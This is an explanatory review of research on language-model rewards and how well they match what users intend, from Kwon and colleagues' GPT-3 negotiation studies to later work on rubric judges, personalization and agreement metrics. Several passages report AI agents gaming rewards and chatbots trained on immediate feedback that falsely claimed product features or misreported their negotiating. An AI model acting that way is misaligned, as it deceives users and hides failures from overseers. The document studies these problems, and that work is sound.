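# Do language-model reward signals match what users intend? Evidence from automated metrics and human raters

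## What is a language-model reward, and what would it mean for it to match a user's intent?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it does more of what earned a high reward. Developers used to write the scoring rule by hand or fit it to large collections of human judgments. Many now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the reward it produces is called a language-model reward. The practical question is whether a system trained on this reward does what its user wanted.

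A user selling a bicycle for $400 might want a software agent to negotiate with buyers "stubbornly but politely". Most people would recognize that style in a transcript, but few could write a formula for it.

### How training by reward works

The agent's state is its situation at a given moment, here the conversation so far. Its action is what it does next, such as sending a message or accepting an offer. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and a trajectory is the record of one run, from the opening message to the deal or the walkout. Training repeats a loop. The agent haggles with a practice partner, usually another program, the reward function scores what happened, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward the choices that came before high scores. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

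r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

That expression has no term for what the user wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a policy optimizes the reward as implemented, whatever the designer had in mind. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain that a good reward is hard to supply because there is no obvious formula for a "versatile" negotiator, and fitting a reward to labeled examples takes a lot of them. A user with different aims needs a new formula or a new set of labels. Writing a sentence of plain English takes very little work by comparison, which is the attraction of letting a language model turn it into a reward.

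### Three forms of language-model reward

The simplest language-model reward is a judgment of an outcome. In Kwon and colleagues' method, the user describes the wanted behavior or supplies a few example negotiations, each labeled yes or no. After a practice run, the software combines four pieces of text into a prompt: a description of the task, the user's description or examples, a written record of what the agent did, and a question about whether that behavior fits the user's objective. The language model, GPT-3 in their experiments, answers in words. A small program converts the answer to 1 or 0, which is the reward.

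A yes-or-no reward is coarse. An agent that holds out for $400 but makes one curt remark may get the same 0 as an agent that gives the bicycle away, and Kwon and colleagues list the binary reward among their method's limitations. Large developers now use related but more detailed rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) for tasks that simple rules cannot check. The language model being trained also evaluates the trajectories, with the help of rubrics, which are lists of written criteria.

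A language model can also write the reward as code, called a reward program. For the bicycle seller, the code might add a point whenever the agent repeats its asking price and subtract five points for any message containing a word from a list of insults. The program then computes every reward without further calls to the language model, and people can read it. Robotics researchers are the main users, because their simulators run for very many steps. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes several such systems. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a task description, then has it revise the reward program using training statistics. Text2Reward revises the program after human feedback. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, add that the code must accurately reflect the original wording as well as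 run without errors. They also caution that a longer description does not necessarily produce a better reward.

Chatbot developers commonly use a score for an answer. One source of scores is a reward model, a model trained on preference data to give an answer a number. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names the usual statistical basis, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

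P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities.

The other source is a language-model judge, a general language model that developers prompt to rate or compare outputs without training a separate reward model. Judges often score outputs against a rubric. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on models that search for sources and write long answers, the judge gives each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1, and each item has a weight. If the bicycle seller's rubric gives weight 2 to "keeps to $400 until the buyer has made three offers" and weight 1 to "stays courteous throughout", an agent that scores 1 on the price and 0.5 on courtesy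 earns 2.5 out of 3. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they also make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

Companies use scores of this kind both in-house and in commercial services. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from them. Claude uses the document to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the rankings. Microsoft lets business customers define a grader that scores a model's answers during fine-tuning, which is additional training for a particular purpose. OpenAI offered a similar service but is withdrawing it, according to its *Graders* documentation.

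Training on an automatic quality score is older than these systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models do the same job as the metrics researchers have long used to evaluate generated text, since both take an output and return a score. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarization systems directly on metrics that counted overlapping words, and some of those systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well.

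### Where the wish can get lost

A score such as word overlap is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. Language-model rewards add a written instruction between the wish and the proxy, and people then judge the resulting behavior. This makes five stages: what the user wants, what the user writes, what earns reward, what the policy learns, and what people see.

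User intent means what the user wants the trained system to do, including what they leave out of their written instructions. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) observes that people state goals imprecisely and rely on shared context to fill the gaps. The bicycle seller types "be stubborn but polite" without mentioning that they are moving house on Friday and would rather accept $350 than keep the bicycle, which a friend would know.

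Next, "stubborn" has to be defined so that a judge or a program can check it. To score their agents, Kwon and colleagues defined a stubborn negotiator as one who repeatedly makes the same proposal. This definition is sensible but narrow. Most people would consider a seller stubborn for staying at $400 while offering to include a lock, but a reward for repetition alone would count against that seller because the proposal has changed.

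Training can then produce a policy that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming. For example, an agent might send "$400, please" forty times in a row. The reward isn't always at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from loopholes in the training environment, such as a bug that makes a practice buyer accept any price after twenty messages. Developers repair a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a faulty environment by fixing the bug.

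A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the reward and the environment are both sound. If every practice buyer opens below $300, an agent that rejects all first offers will score perfectly in training, but it will also reject the real buyer who opens at $420. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a policy behaves as intended in training but pursues something else in use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses both this problem and the risk that training on human feedback rewards the appearance of correctness instead of success at the task. For example, the seller may read only the agent's closing summary, "I held firm as long as I could", when the agent gave way at the first counteroffer. If the seller approves and that approval is used in the next round of training, the reward will reflect the seller's mistake.

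A loss at any stage of this process could leave the user unhappy, so an experiment that measures only final satisfaction can detect a loss but can't identify the stage at which it occurred.

### Four things that researchers call "intent"

Studies cannot observe a user's intent directly, so they infer it from different kinds of evidence. Some use the written instruction, such as a seller telling a haggling agent to be "stubborn but polite". Others show the seller two transcripts and record which one they prefer. A satisfaction rating measures how well the seller thinks a single result went, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5. Studies can also look at what the seller does afterward, such as using the agent again to sell a sofa or taking over the conversation by hand. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes the preferences people report, the preferences their behavior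 reveals, and deeper preferences that may differ from both. Behavior is not automatically the best evidence of intent, since someone who always gives in when haggling may want an agent precisely because it will not.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced a case in which these traces conflict. They trained shopping chatbots on preferences between pairs of conversations, with a language model playing the customer. For one version, the simulated customer gave its preferences straight after the conversation, and for the other, it was first shown how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave them requirements such as "must have 8K resolution". Each participant questioned one of the two chatbots about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement.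 Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Utility as the experimenters defined it | −0.16 | 0.43 |

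Utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price at which the requirement could be met, divided by the price the participant paid. By the first rating, the two chatbots are about equally good, with a slight edge for the one that misled its customers. In the team's example conversations, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed 8K resolution for screens that did not have it. That chatbot does much worse when judged by the written instruction or by returns. The participants were acting on requirements the experimenters had assigned and were not spending their own money, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real shops. The gap is still large enough that a report of user satisfaction is incomplete unless it states when the users were asked.

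In ordinary chatbot use, ratings can also diverge from users' stated priorities, though less obviously. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed data from 1,396 people who stated how much seven qualities of AI responses, including factuality and safety, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, as with text measures of the seven qualities. People who valued a quality highly still favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when they rated. Similarly, "don't drop the price at the first counteroffer" may be a better guide to the bicycle seller's ratings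 than "stubborn".

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal by their choices are not a sufficient target, because these preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to people's circumstances. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that a preference between two outputs does not directly measure whether a particular person feels that an agent's behavior reflects their own values and goals.

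### Why every test uses a stand-in

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, R\*, which would express the user's wish exactly, from the proxy, R̂, which drives the training. The proxy's error is R̂ − R\*, which nobody can compute because nobody has R\*. Asking the user does not supply R\*, since an answer is only more evidence of the wish. For some wishes, a finished R\* may not exist. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research which holds that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

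Experimenters therefore choose a reference reward, which they treat as the user's true wish when they score another reward against it. Call it R_ref. If all three rewards share a scale, then

R̂ − R\* = (R̂ − R_ref) + (R_ref − R\*)

and the experiment measures only the first bracket. A language-model reward can agree perfectly with the reference and still miss what the user wanted, by exactly as much as the reference does.

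Experimenters can invent the reference by writing a definition, such as "repeats the same proposal", and having a computer check thousands of trajectories against it. The results are easy to obtain and repeat, but they reflect the experimenters' own idea of stubbornness. Real people can instead choose between trajectories without having to define anything, but a preference does not show whether either trajectory was good enough or which part of it determined the choice. Ratings do address whether a result was good enough, but they also depend on how each person uses the scale and on what the rater knew at the time, as the shoppers' second thoughts about their purchases show. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the user's true reward is not available in practice. They used invented definitions for most of their negotiation experiments, then asked ten people to rate agents trained on styles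 those people had chosen.

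## Can a prompted language model reward an agent for what its user asked?

Kwon and colleagues evaluated their experiments first with automated scoring and then with human raters, a pattern that much later work followed. Because GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of human writing, they expected it to have enough common sense about behavior that users could convey what they wanted with a few examples or a single phrase.

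### From a wish to a 0 or a 1

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A user who wants an agent that turns down stingy offers adds examples to the prompt, each consisting of a proposed split, a response to it, and a "yes" or "no" for whether that response was desirable. GPT-3 then labels the agent's response to a new split "yes" or "no", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

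In the rare cases when GPT-3 answers in some other form, the software skips that round. The user supplies the examples once, before training, and GPT-3 never changes. Queries were expensive, so for the two simpler tasks the team collected GPT-3's answers in advance and reused them as rewards.

Kwon and colleagues measured labeling accuracy and agent accuracy. Labeling accuracy is the share of rewards given during training that match the reference reward, which here is the team's own definition of what the user wanted. Agent accuracy is the share of the trained policy's behavior that satisfies that definition. A reward can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

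### Three tasks with invented wishes

GPT-3's rewards beat a comparison method in all three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation task, the comparison was a small neural network trained on the same examples in numerical form. In the matrix games, it was GPT-3 itself, prompted to choose outcomes with no mention of what the user wanted.

| Task | Labeling accuracy, comparison | Labeling accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, comparison | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, reference reward |
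|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game, the agent played the person receiving the offer. Behavioral economists have found that people will give up money to punish an unfair proposal, and the team based its five invented users on that finding. One refuses any offer below 30% of the total, and another refuses any below 60%. Two more refuse unfair offers only when they would receive less than $10 and $100, respectively. The last refuses everything except an equal split. The prompt to GPT-3 included examples but did not state these rules.

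With ten examples, GPT-3 and the small network labeled about equally well. With one example and a short explanation of its label, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the network got much worse. The network could not read text, so it learned without the explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labeling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67 points and agent accuracy by 28.8. Both drops are larger than GPT-3's 24-point lead over the network in the table. Most of GPT-3's advantage therefore seems to come from using the explanation rather than from a special ability to generalize from one example.

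The matrix games gave GPT-3 no examples at all. Two players each choose one of two actions, which makes four possible outcomes. In the version of the game of Chicken that the team used, the players' payoffs in those outcomes are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). The user's wish is a textbook concept:

- Total welfare means the largest sum of payoffs, which the first three outcomes share.
- Equality means equal payoffs, so (2, 2) and (0, 0) both qualify.
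- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, means that the worse-off player gets as much as possible, which only (2, 2) achieves.
- Pareto-optimality means that neither player could gain without the other losing, which is true of the first three.

GPT-3 had to define the concept, reason step by step and pick every outcome that matched it. An answer that included any wrong outcome scored 0 for labeling.

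This strict marking explains how agents could reach 0.88 on labels that scored 0.61. The labeler has to find every right outcome, but the agent needs to learn only one. If GPT-3 names (2, 2) as the sole Pareto-optimal outcome in Chicken, it misses two others, but an agent that always reaches (2, 2) still does what the user asked. Agents scored 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two objectives. GPT-3 also got the definition of Rawlsian fairness partly wrong, describing what one player could expect against a self-interested opponent.

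The four games are standard textbook examples, so they were probably in GPT-3's training data. To test how much the model relied on memory, the team shuffled which payoffs belonged to which actions. Stating what the user wanted raised labeling accuracy by 48 points with the familiar payoffs and by 36 points with the shuffled ones, so recall accounted for some of the gain but not most of it. The team had also tuned its wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the test, which may have slightly inflated the result.

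Of the three tasks, DealOrNoDeal is the most like selling a bicycle. An agent called Alice and a fixed partner program called Bob divide up some books, hats and balls. Each has a private value for every item, can earn at most 10 points, and gets nothing if they fail to agree. They exchange coded moves, such as "propose" followed by quantities, for up to 100 turns. The team defined four negotiating styles for Alice. A stubborn Alice repeats the same proposal, a versatile one never makes a proposal twice, a competitive one ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer. The team gave GPT-3 three labeled sample negotiations for each style, with short explanations but no definitions.

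Agents trained on GPT-3's rewards negotiated in the defined style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the reference reward. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the difficulty of learning to negotiate, and little of it from GPT-3's judgments. The styles were also easy to tell apart. On average, the competitive Alice finished 2.92 points ahead of Bob, while the push-over Alice finished 2.95 points behind. Almost all of the versatile Alice's messages within a negotiation were different from one another, compared with about half of the stubborn Alice's.

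In one sample negotiation, Alice, the stubborn negotiator, keeps asking for the hat and a ball while Bob keeps asking for the hat. They never reach a deal, so both get nothing. Alice's behavior fits the team's definition of stubbornness, but someone who wanted a stubborn negotiator would probably have wanted to get the hat.

### When labels and agents come apart

Kwon and colleagues observed that the trained agents' accuracy tracked the accuracy of the labels in the Ultimatum Game, but in their other results the two differed considerably.

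For the versatile style, the small network labeled about as accurately as GPT-3. It did so by answering "no" 96% of the time, when about 70% of the correct labels were "no". Raw accuracy makes any labeler that favors the more common answer look better than it is. An agent that almost never receives a reward of 1 has little to learn from, and the agents trained with the network did much worse than those trained with GPT-3.

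GPT-2, an older model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, was 15 points less accurate than GPT-3 at labeling across the negotiating styles, but the agents trained on its labels were 49 points worse. Its labels were right about three-quarters of the time, yet those agents did as asked less than a third of the time. In the matrix games, by contrast, poor labels produced good agents. The effect on the agent depends on which labels are wrong. Missing one of several acceptable outcomes doesn't hurt the agent, while withholding nearly all rewards, or rewarding the wrong behavior, can ruin the training.

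### How much the wording matters

The team tested whether the method depends on a carefully tuned prompt, which would make it little use to ordinary people. For the stubborn style, the original prompt gave a labeling accuracy of 0.97. Average accuracy fell to 0.91 when the team replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare word "froward", to 0.93 when it used different sample negotiations, including sets in which every label was "yes" or every label was "no", and to 0.79 when it changed or omitted the explanations. All of these figures are above the 0.58 of the small network, which needed hundreds of additional labeled negotiations to match GPT-3.

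The task description mattered least. Removing it from the Ultimatum Game prompt raised labeling accuracy by about 8 points with one explained example and lowered it by about 4 points with ten unexplained ones. These results suggest that a user with limited patience would do best to focus on explaining the reasons behind each label.

### Ten people with wishes of their own

Until then, the team had written both the wishes and the definitions used to score them. In the pilot study, ten people chose a negotiating style for themselves. They could pick one of the four existing styles, without being told how the team defined them, or name another. Four chose accommodating styles such as polite, considerate or push-over, four chose styles such as stubborn, competitive or ambitious, and two chose versatile.

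Each person then read ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style and picked one that showed the chosen style, one that didn't, and a third that could do either. They answered "yes" or "no" to whether each showed the style and gave a short explanation. The team put these examples into the prompt and trained an agent on GPT-3's verdicts. It also trained a second agent for the same person after flipping every "yes" and "no", which should produce the opposite style.

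Both agents played ten new negotiations, and each participant rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents matched the style that participant had asked for. This made the participants first-party raters, whereas a third-party rater judges behavior against someone else's wish. The agents trained on the correct labels averaged 3.72 and those trained on flipped labels averaged 1.56, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

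This is evidence that three labeled examples can steer an agent in a direction its user recognizes, but it is much weaker evidence of how closely the agent follows the user's wish. Any reward that captured even a rough sense of "polite" should beat one trained on its opposite. A harder test would have compared the agent with an ordinary negotiator, which the team already had because one had produced the ten sample negotiations. If the ordinary agent had scored 3.5, the 3.72 would look modest. The ratings also came from only ten people, and the pilot did not compare GPT-3's individual verdicts with those its users would have given. Kwon and colleagues call the study a pilot and list a larger user study as future work.

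*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later used the harder kind of comparison, for written answers instead of negotiations. Raters compared answers from a language model before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. By majority vote, human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the untrained one in 8.7%, with ties in the other 40.6%. A majority of four language-model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the untrained one in 13.3%. The human raters were non-experts and the sample was small. Still, the large share of ties shows how often training makes no difference that people notice, which a comparison with an opposite would hide.

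### What one word means to thirty people

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, measured how often a language-model reward agrees with a person's own judgment on new cases, which the pilot had not measured. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, is designed to allow for people who may still be working out what they want.

In the first study, 21 participants watched a blue agent gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with an owner. They judged whether the agent behaved respectfully.

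1. The software sorted recorded runs into groups of similar behavior and showed the participant one typical run from each. The participant explained in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.
2. A language model guessed what the participant was basing these judgments on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent picked up garbage. The participant responded and could go back and revise the earlier explanations.
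3. The software found a run that the model was unsure about and asked the participant to explain that one too. It measured certainty by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful".

The dialogue took 16 minutes on average, and the full conversation then went into the model's prompt. For any new run, the reward was 1 if the model assigned "respectful" the higher probability and 0 otherwise. In the second study, nine participants went through a similar process for Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve and will harm someone either way.

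Afterward, each participant labeled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test the rewards and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison. They also tested a version of Kwon and colleagues' method that used the participant's explained examples but not the reflective dialogue.

| Source of the reward | Respectful agent (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
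| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Method adapted from Kwon and colleagues | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on that person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on all participants' labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on "respectful" and "disrespectful" cases, so a labeler that always gives the same answer gets 50%. The second gives ordinary accuracy.

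These figures are far below the 0.90 that GPT-3 achieved on invented wishes. On the car dilemmas, the adapted method was barely better than chance. The dialogue improved on the adapted method by 9 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second, where the interval is wide (4 to 27) because there were few participants.

Differences in people's ideas of respect help explain the drop. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a fuller account of the same studies, lists twelve features that participants used. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Others considered whether the agent entered an orchard while its owner was away, or allowed trespassing if the neighbor had trespassed first. Only one pair of participants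 relied on the same set of features. The network trained on everybody's labels did no better than chance on respect, despite having 21 times as much data as the personal networks, because it averaged 21 people's definitions and matched none of them.

Some of these features depend on the order of events, such as whether the agent picks up garbage before taking apples. A prompted language model can, at least in principle, reward such features because it is given the whole trajectory, whereas a reward computed from one moment at a time cannot express them.

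On the car dilemmas, participants agreed with each other more, and simple networks trained on 30 labels did better than the dialogue. Blair and colleagues conclude that individual dialogue is most useful when people differ and data is scarce. But 30 labels are quick to collect, since participants labeled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, less time than the dialogue took.

The dialogue may also have outperformed the adapted method for either of two reasons. It may have produced a better reward by helping people express what they already thought, or it may have changed what they wanted by moving them toward criteria that the model had proposed. Several participants said in interviews that their definition of respect had changed during the session, partly because of the model's suggestions, and they labeled the test scenarios after that change. The adapted method used only what they had said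 before the reflection, so it may have scored lower for accurately describing an earlier opinion.

Blair and colleagues did not train agents on these rewards. They cite Kwon and colleagues' observation that agent accuracy follows reward accuracy, but the GPT-2 results give reason not to rely on it, particularly for rewards that are wrong about a third of the time.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-3 and the models behind the dialogue system (GPT-3.5 according to the 2025 account, GPT-4 Turbo according to the 2024 one) are many generations out of date. Newer models have removed some sources of error. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two routes through a small grid better served a stated goal. Several small Qwen2.5 models did poorly, mainly because they miscounted how often a route reached the goal square. GPT-4.1, which could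 write and run Python code to do the counting, labeled all 100 test pairs correctly.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, followed the same two steps, labels and then agents, in a more realistic setting. Their agents operate Android phones by tapping and typing. Nine graduate students watched 931 recorded runs and marked each as a success or a failure. Language models from five families, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged the same runs using six different methods. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and was highest with a simple prompt containing the instruction, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. Two students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges matched the final labels about as often as the students matched each other.

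The team then trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. One run used a rule-based program that checks the phone's state, and the other three each used a different language model with the simple prompt.

| Source of the reward | Labeling accuracy | Trained agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
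| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards produced more successful agents, as in the Ultimatum Game. The checker's large lead may be inflated, because the same checker also decided whether the finished agents had succeeded, so its agent had trained on the exact test. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen is fairer. They were equally accurate overall, but GPT-5.2 was right in 93.7% of the cases it called a success, while Qwen was right in 80.2%, so Qwen more often rewarded failures. GPT-5.2's agent did slightly better at its best point in training, but the two agents performed equally well on the full set of tasks by the end. Wang and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

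Qwen typically erred by overlooking part of what the user asked. It accepted half-finished tasks and ignored conditions in the instruction, such as a request for the "nearest" parking lot. GPT-5-mini tended to be too strict and sometimes missed a success that was visible only midway through a run. A user would notice Qwen's kind of error in the agent's behavior, while GPT-5-mini's kind mostly slows the agent's learning.

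Developers are training agents on verdicts of this quality. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose reward depends partly on yes-or-no verdicts from a Qwen3 model. On 100 trajectories, these verdicts matched human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports that a judge of computer-use agents agreed with experts 90% of the time but had an F1 score of only 77%. The F1 score falls when a judge misses successes or wrongly accepts failures.

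### How fully the user has written the wish down

In most of these newer tests, the human raters checked whether the agent had carried out an instruction that someone else wrote. That is an easier standard to meet than satisfying a particular person. Researchers who study personal preferences often invent them, as Kwon and colleagues did. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses simulated users who want to be asked only one question, or who speak only Italian, and some of these preferences come with a rule that gives a reward of 1 or 0. Such preferences are easy to score because they are precise.

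When the preference is spelled out in this way, current language-model judges agree closely with human raters. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether phone agents respect a user's habits, and breaks each preference into separate criteria. On 100 runs, a language-model judge and human annotators agreed in 97% of cases about whether the agent had completed the personalized task. One annotator checked each run, using the same written criteria as the judge. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a list of criteria reliably, but doesn't establish whether the list captures what a user cares about.

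Agreement is much lower when the wish is brief. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a small Llama model assigned the training reward after reading one sentence about what the user wanted to hear. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same responses and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.438, compared with 0.745 between Claude and GPT-4.1-mini on a more concretely defined score. The researchers note that the sentence left much unspecified, including the user's taste in writing style and tolerance for clichés. The Llama model is also much weaker than GPT-4.1-mini, so the brevity of the wish may not explain the whole difference.

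Larger models have not solved the problem for personal taste. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found correlations of only about 0.3 between human ratings of personalized answers and scores from both purpose-trained reward models and stronger judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even trained human annotators agreed only moderately. The paper argues that, ideally, personalized answers should be judged by the user they were written for. A low correlation with outsiders' ratings could mean that the model, the outsiders, or both have misread the user.

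A longer description helps only if the model can use it. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 a page-long description, like one a careful user might write, of a goal such as giving insulin to a diabetes patient with as little health risk as possible. In one condition, the model wrote a reward function directly as code. In the other, it first helped choose a few measurable features, such as the patient's blood sugar. It then compared pairs of imagined outcomes and chose the one that better fitted the description, and an algorithm worked out how much weight to give each feature.

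The team scored each reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched a reference reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the insulin goal, the directly written code scored 0.27 and the reward built from comparisons scored 0.85. Both used the same model and description, so the improvement came from how the team had the model apply the description. But in a traffic task that required balancing speed against safe distances, neither approach scored above 0.2, even when the description came from a model that had read the reference reward's code. No people took part in these tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether users could choose sensibly between imagined outcomes, some of which are physically impossible.

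## How can the match between a reward and a person's preferences be put into a number?

GPT-3's labels in the negotiation task scored 0.90 and the better insulin reward scored 0.85, but these scores are on different scales. The 0.90 is the share of yes-or-no labels that were correct, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The 0.85 measures how closely two rankings of trajectories agree, so a random ranking would score about 0. Researchers use several such metrics, which differ in what an experimenter needs to compute them, and a bad reward can score well on any of them.

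### Accuracy and the base rate

Measuring labeling accuracy requires a reference label for every trajectory, and the result is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the correct label is "no" for 70 of 100 negotiations. A labeler that always answers "no" is 70% accurate, but an agent trained on its labels learns nothing because every negotiation receives a reward of 0.

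Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each kept its own share of "yes" and "no". For the labeler that always answers "no", p_o is 0.70 and p_e is 1.00 × 0.70 + 0.00 × 0.30 = 0.70, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

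The small network in Kwon and colleagues' experiments came close to this extreme for the versatile style, answering "no" 96% of the time. At that rate, it would answer "yes" to four of the 100 negotiations. Even if all four were right, its accuracy would be 74% and its kappa 0.18, so the network had learned very little about versatility. If all four were wrong, the figures would be 66% and −0.08.

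Kappa also has a weakness, because it treats rewarding a bad negotiation the same as failing to reward a good one. Two labelers could each judge 80 of the 100 negotiations correctly but make different mistakes. A strict one answers "yes" to only 10 of the 30 good negotiations and to none of the bad ones. A lenient one answers "yes" to all 30 good negotiations and to 20 bad ones. Kappa is 0.41 for the strict labeler and 0.60 for the lenient one, yet 40% of the lenient labeler's rewards go to behavior the user does not want.

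Precision and recall measure the two mistakes separately. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right (100% for the strict labeler, 60% for the lenient one), and recall is the share of good cases that get a "yes" (33% and 100%). *FOUNDER* (2025), which describes a system that turns text prompts into rewards, argues that precision matters more in training, because rewarding poor behavior by mistake can lead to reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. But a labeler can also be too strict, as the small network was, so both figures are needed.

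### Scoring the trained agent

Agent accuracy measures what the user will see, but it requires a full training run for every reward, and it depends on how well the training worked as well as on the quality of the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward looks bad if the algorithm fails to learn from it, while a bad one looks good if its flaw never matters in the test environment.

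For example, the bicycle seller would most like to sell at $400, would accept $350, and would least like to keep the bicycle. A faulty reward puts $400 first but ranks keeping the bicycle above selling at $350. An agent trained on this reward does what the seller wants if a buyer will pay $400, but if no one will, it turns down $350 and the seller keeps the bicycle.

Training on the reference reward doesn't guarantee a good agent. Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained on the reference reward for the competitive style ended more negotiations without a deal. Both sides then got nothing, so Alice did not finish ahead of Bob. An agent trained on a language model's labels can therefore outscore one trained on the reference reward, even if the labels are no better.

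### From pairs of trajectories to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Experimenters can avoid both the reference reward and the training run by asking a person which of two trajectories they prefer, then checking whether the reward scores that one higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does, and guessing gives 50%. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. In its simplest form, it is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

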